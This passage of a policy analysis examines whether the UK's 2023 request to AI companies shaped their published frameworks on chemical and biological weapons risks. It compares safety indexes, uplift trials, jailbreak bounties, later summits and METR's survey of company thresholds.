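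These accounts contain far more than anything the companies wrote in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, still give chemistry less attention than biology.

Of the four companies, the experts singled out Meta for criticism on this subject. They praised its analysis of possible attacks but found its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks, "despite this being a severe threat vector". The Future of Life Institute does not explain what was missing. The criticism is hard to reconcile with the fact that Meta described attack scenarios in detail and rated its own model as high risk. It may concern the thresholds, which the experts said Meta had not disclosed.

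The Index found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the main model under review. Anthropic had run trials on its previous model, Opus 4.6, and Google had used results from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had not mentioned a new randomised trial since releasing GPT-5. One expert called the lack of trials "a big threat vector".

Companies have a partial excuse, since they now replace models so quickly that a laboratory trial may finish after the model it tested is out of date. But a result for an older model can at least show that the danger already existed with that model, even though it cannot show that a newer, more capable one is safe.

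None of the companies had independent experts verify its dangerous capability tests and its interpretation of them. Outsiders did test some models directly. According to the Future of Life Institute, these tests covered biology or CBRN risks for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark. For Opus 4.7, the institute lists outside pre-release tests only for hacking and alignment.

Anthropic and OpenAI also paid outsiders to look for ways around their biological safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got answers to all five of its test questions. The Index gives contradictory accounts of Meta's bug bounties, saying in one part that they cover catastrophic risks and in another that the Meta AI programme is limited to privacy and security flaws.

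### How far to trust the newer grades

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report. It also could not assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because they disclose too little. The experts' biographies list work on machine learning, governance and policy, but none mentions biosecurity. The experts were therefore better placed to notice a missing test than to judge the quality of a biology test.

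The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several members of the panel share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns could have made the grades harsher, but they matter less for a factual finding such as the absence of an uplift trial, which a company could easily disprove if it were wrong.

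Mistral, which got the lowest score, told Axios that the Index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add whatever safeguards they need, and that outsiders can examine an open model. Businesses can add safeguards, but someone who wants help with a weapon will not. A company that releases open models can also still run its own tests, and the Index records no chemical or biological tests for Mistral's main model.

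Microsoft does appear in AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, who also worked on the Cambridge review. As of July 2025, Microsoft scored 3 per cent overall and zero for preventing misuse. Stein-Perlman used a much harsher standard than the Cambridge group, giving even Anthropic only 27 per cent overall and 12 per cent for preventing misuse. Neither this scorecard nor the Index covers Amazon or Inflection.

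## Did the request change what companies wrote about these risks?

Companies now publish far more about biological and chemical weapons than they did in autumn 2023. The UK's request may have contributed, but companies were also under other pressures to publish more, some of which predated the request.

### Who claimed the credit

Ministers made only a modest claim about the request's effect. In their statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November 2023, they wrote that publishing a policy "formalises" a company's "own position on AI Safety". A company can only formalise a position it already holds. The UK Government had also acknowledged in its press release that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action.

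Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, gave evidence to MPs the day before that statement. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), records the chair asking him for the summit's significant accomplishments. Clifford named the new international attention to AI safety, the Bletchley declaration, a planned scientific report, an agreement on government testing and two further summits. He did not mention the company policies. This proves little, because the question was about the summit rather than the weeks before it, but he evidently did not see the policies as one of the main results.

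Clifford also thought private companies knew too little about the most extreme biological threats to test for them adequately, which is a reason to doubt how much their policies could achieve on weapons.

Anthropic comes closest of the companies to crediting the UK. It opened its page on capability scaling by welcoming the government's support for the idea, and added that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. The next sentence, about Anthropic's own policy of 19 September, begins "This motivated the publication". "This" could mean the government's support or Anthropic's wish for other developers to follow.

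Donelan's letter dates from the same month, so Anthropic published its policy less than three weeks after receiving it. That was enough time to bring publication forward but hardly enough to write the policy. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive said instead that the company developed the policy because the risks of such a fast-moving technology are difficult to measure.

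Google cites the UK guidance in version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. Google wrote that a "broader conversation" about such frameworks had informed its own, and a footnote links first to the guidance, then to pages from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. Google's staff therefore knew the guidance and still thought it relevant two years later, but they did not say which ideas they took from it or trace the CBRN threshold to any of the five sources.

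The idea of scaling policies probably passed from METR and Anthropic to the government, which brought it to a wider audience. METR says it introduced the idea in 2023, while Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* calls the company's own policy the first of its kind. Anthropic published that policy a week before METR, then called ARC Evals, made the general case for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) on 26 September. The government's guidance came out a month later, and METR's parent organisation at the time, the Alignment Research Center, helped officials with it.

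### What was already under way

OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for biological risks before Donelan sent the letter, so the request did not prompt the results they gave or linked to. All seven companies had also promised the White House in July to test for biological and chemical risks. Amazon nevertheless left these risks out of its response, which suggests that the letter did little to direct companies towards them.

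The unfinished frameworks are better evidence of UK influence. Less than eight weeks after promising a framework in its response, OpenAI published it, and Google DeepMind followed its exploratory scheme with biology thresholds the next May. The request gave both companies an occasion to explain publicly what they were working on, and plans are harder to drop once they are public.

OpenAI was already setting up a team for this work, so it had probably decided to write a framework before it told the government about it. Google DeepMind's eventual framework, in which a test result triggers safeguards, looked more like Anthropic's policy than the company's own response to the government's request.

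The dates also suggest that later summits mattered more than the letter. Four of the six companies that later wrote frameworks set their first thresholds for these weapons close to a summit. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published theirs around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025.

### The other pressures

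President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three days after the guidance came out. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, including any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. Emran Mian, a senior official in the UK's science ministry, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the order dealt with many of the same issues as the UK's work, and that the two governments had talked beforehand.

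President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave companies a stronger reason than the UK's letter had to test their models for biological weapons risk, but less reason to publish a policy, because the reports went to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 explain the published frameworks much better than the request does. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 companies that agreed to publish a framework before the Paris summit. They also agreed to state which severe risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The announcement mentions misuse "by bad actors" but not biological or chemical weapons. Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed the commitments and later published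 a framework that does not cover these weapons.

The UK may still deserve some credit for the Seoul commitments. It secured them together with South Korea and presented them as building on Bletchley. Their main requirements, that companies set thresholds and be willing to stop, match the guidance's section on capability scaling. If the 2023 request changed what Microsoft, Meta and Amazon later wrote about weapons, it most likely did so through the Seoul commitments.

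However, the announcement also names the US commitments and a G7 code of conduct as foundations. In it, Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices like those in OpenAI's framework, which was already five months old.

Two later sets of rules are more explicit about weapons. One is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by METR, which requires companies that sign it to address risks including CBRN attacks and accidents. Signatories must set measurable levels for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

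California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

All twelve companies in the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison already had a framework. Both sets of rules came later that year, so they cannot explain why those frameworks exist, but they make it harder for a company to withdraw its framework or drop CBRN weapons from it.

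Companies have also learned from each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes emerging industry practices for testing whether a model could help with CBRN weapons. All six companies that answered the UK's request and now have a framework belong to the Forum, which probably explains some of the similarity between their frameworks.

### How similar the frameworks have become

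Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, updated in December 2025, cover biological weapons, and eight clearly cover chemical weapons. The framework from Naver, a South Korean company, might also cover chemical weapons, since its example of misuse is "biochemical weaponization".

| Companies | Frameworks | Cover biological weapons | Cover chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a policy for Bletchley | 6 | 6 | 6 |
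| Did not | 6 | 5 | 2, or 3 with Naver |

The companies in the first row have become more consistent. In 2023, five of them mentioned biology in their responses and three mentioned chemistry.

Cohere is the exception on biology because it concentrates on risks to its business customers. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that every frontier lab's safety framework made some reference to biological risk, which is true only if Cohere does not count as a frontier lab.

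The five companies in the second row (Magic, Naver, G42, xAI and NVIDIA) are the nearest thing to a control group. They published nothing for Bletchley, yet all now cover biological weapons, which suggests that the other companies would probably have covered the subject without Donelan's letter. The comparison is imperfect because the government may have written to some of these five too, and xAI attended the summit.

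The gap between the two rows is much wider for chemical weapons. The White House commitments, which covered the same six companies, are a more likely cause than UK influence, because the guidance barely mentioned chemical weapons.

### How the thresholds differ

Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, and all nine apply them to biology. Magic and G42 cover only biological weapons, while the other seven also cover chemical ones. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, according to METR.

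Most of the nine companies are worried about a model that helps someone without much training, but they differ on how much training that person has. OpenAI describes a novice with a basic relevant technical background, whereas G42 describes someone with only introductory experience of biology. Magic bases its threshold on what the person could achieve, and a model reaches it if a non-expert could use its help to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

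The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI and Google exclude today's rival chatbots from the comparison, whereas Amazon asks what a model adds to other publicly available research or tools, which could include those chatbots. If two companies released equally capable models, only one might therefore cross its developer's threshold.

xAI is the only one of the nine to give a number. It worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. If there were 200 of these questions, it could answer at most nine.

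xAI's number is the closest any company has come to the testable thresholds that the UK suggested. But it measures how often a model refuses, while the other companies' thresholds describe what a model can do. A knowledgeable model that declines to answer could therefore get a good rating, as it could under Microsoft's definition of low risk.

### Which parts of the guidance became common

METR checked the frameworks for nine features, all of which have some counterpart in the guidance. The table shows how many frameworks, out of twelve, had each feature in the March and December editions.

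| Feature | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | 12 |
| Safeguards for models in use | 11 | 12 |
| Oversight of the policy | 10 | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |

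METR counted what companies wrote, however weak the wording. It also used Anthropic's policy from before the 2026 rewrite, when the company still promised to pause unilaterally. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, the institute's Sarah Myers West described that pledge as core to Anthropic's safety effort. A feature can therefore still count as common after a leading company has weakened it.

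Some of the guidance's most useful ideas for biological weapons did not become standard. Google, for example, still makes no firm promise to tell governments when a model reaches a threshold, and most thresholds for these weapons are still loosely worded. Outside testing has become more common, but a company can meet METR's criterion for oversight just by stating its intentions.

None of METR's nine features concerns training data. The UK Government's guidance added data controls, among other things, to the July commitments, so if it had strongly influenced company policies, they would probably mention audits of training data for weapons information. Instead, companies mostly took up ideas that the White House, METR or Anthropic had already promoted. Companies may remove dangerous data without mentioning it in their frameworks, but in that case the guidance did not change what they wrote.

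### How strong the causal case is

The request almost certainly caused the seven responses, because the companies wrote them to answer it. There is little evidence that it changed what they wrote in 2023 about weapons. It is more plausible that the request helped produce the later thresholds through the Seoul summit, but the White House, METR and Anthropic would also have contributed.

Company records could answer much of this question. If OpenAI had a draft with CBRN risk levels in August 2023, those levels could not have come from the UK's request. If it started writing only in October, the request would look much more important. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could show whether they began work on thresholds after Bletchley or only after signing the Seoul commitments.

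The government has not published Donelan's letter, a full list of the companies that received it, or the drafts of the guidance it shared with them. Comparing those drafts with successive versions of the companies' responses would show whether any company added or changed a passage about weapons after seeing the guidance.
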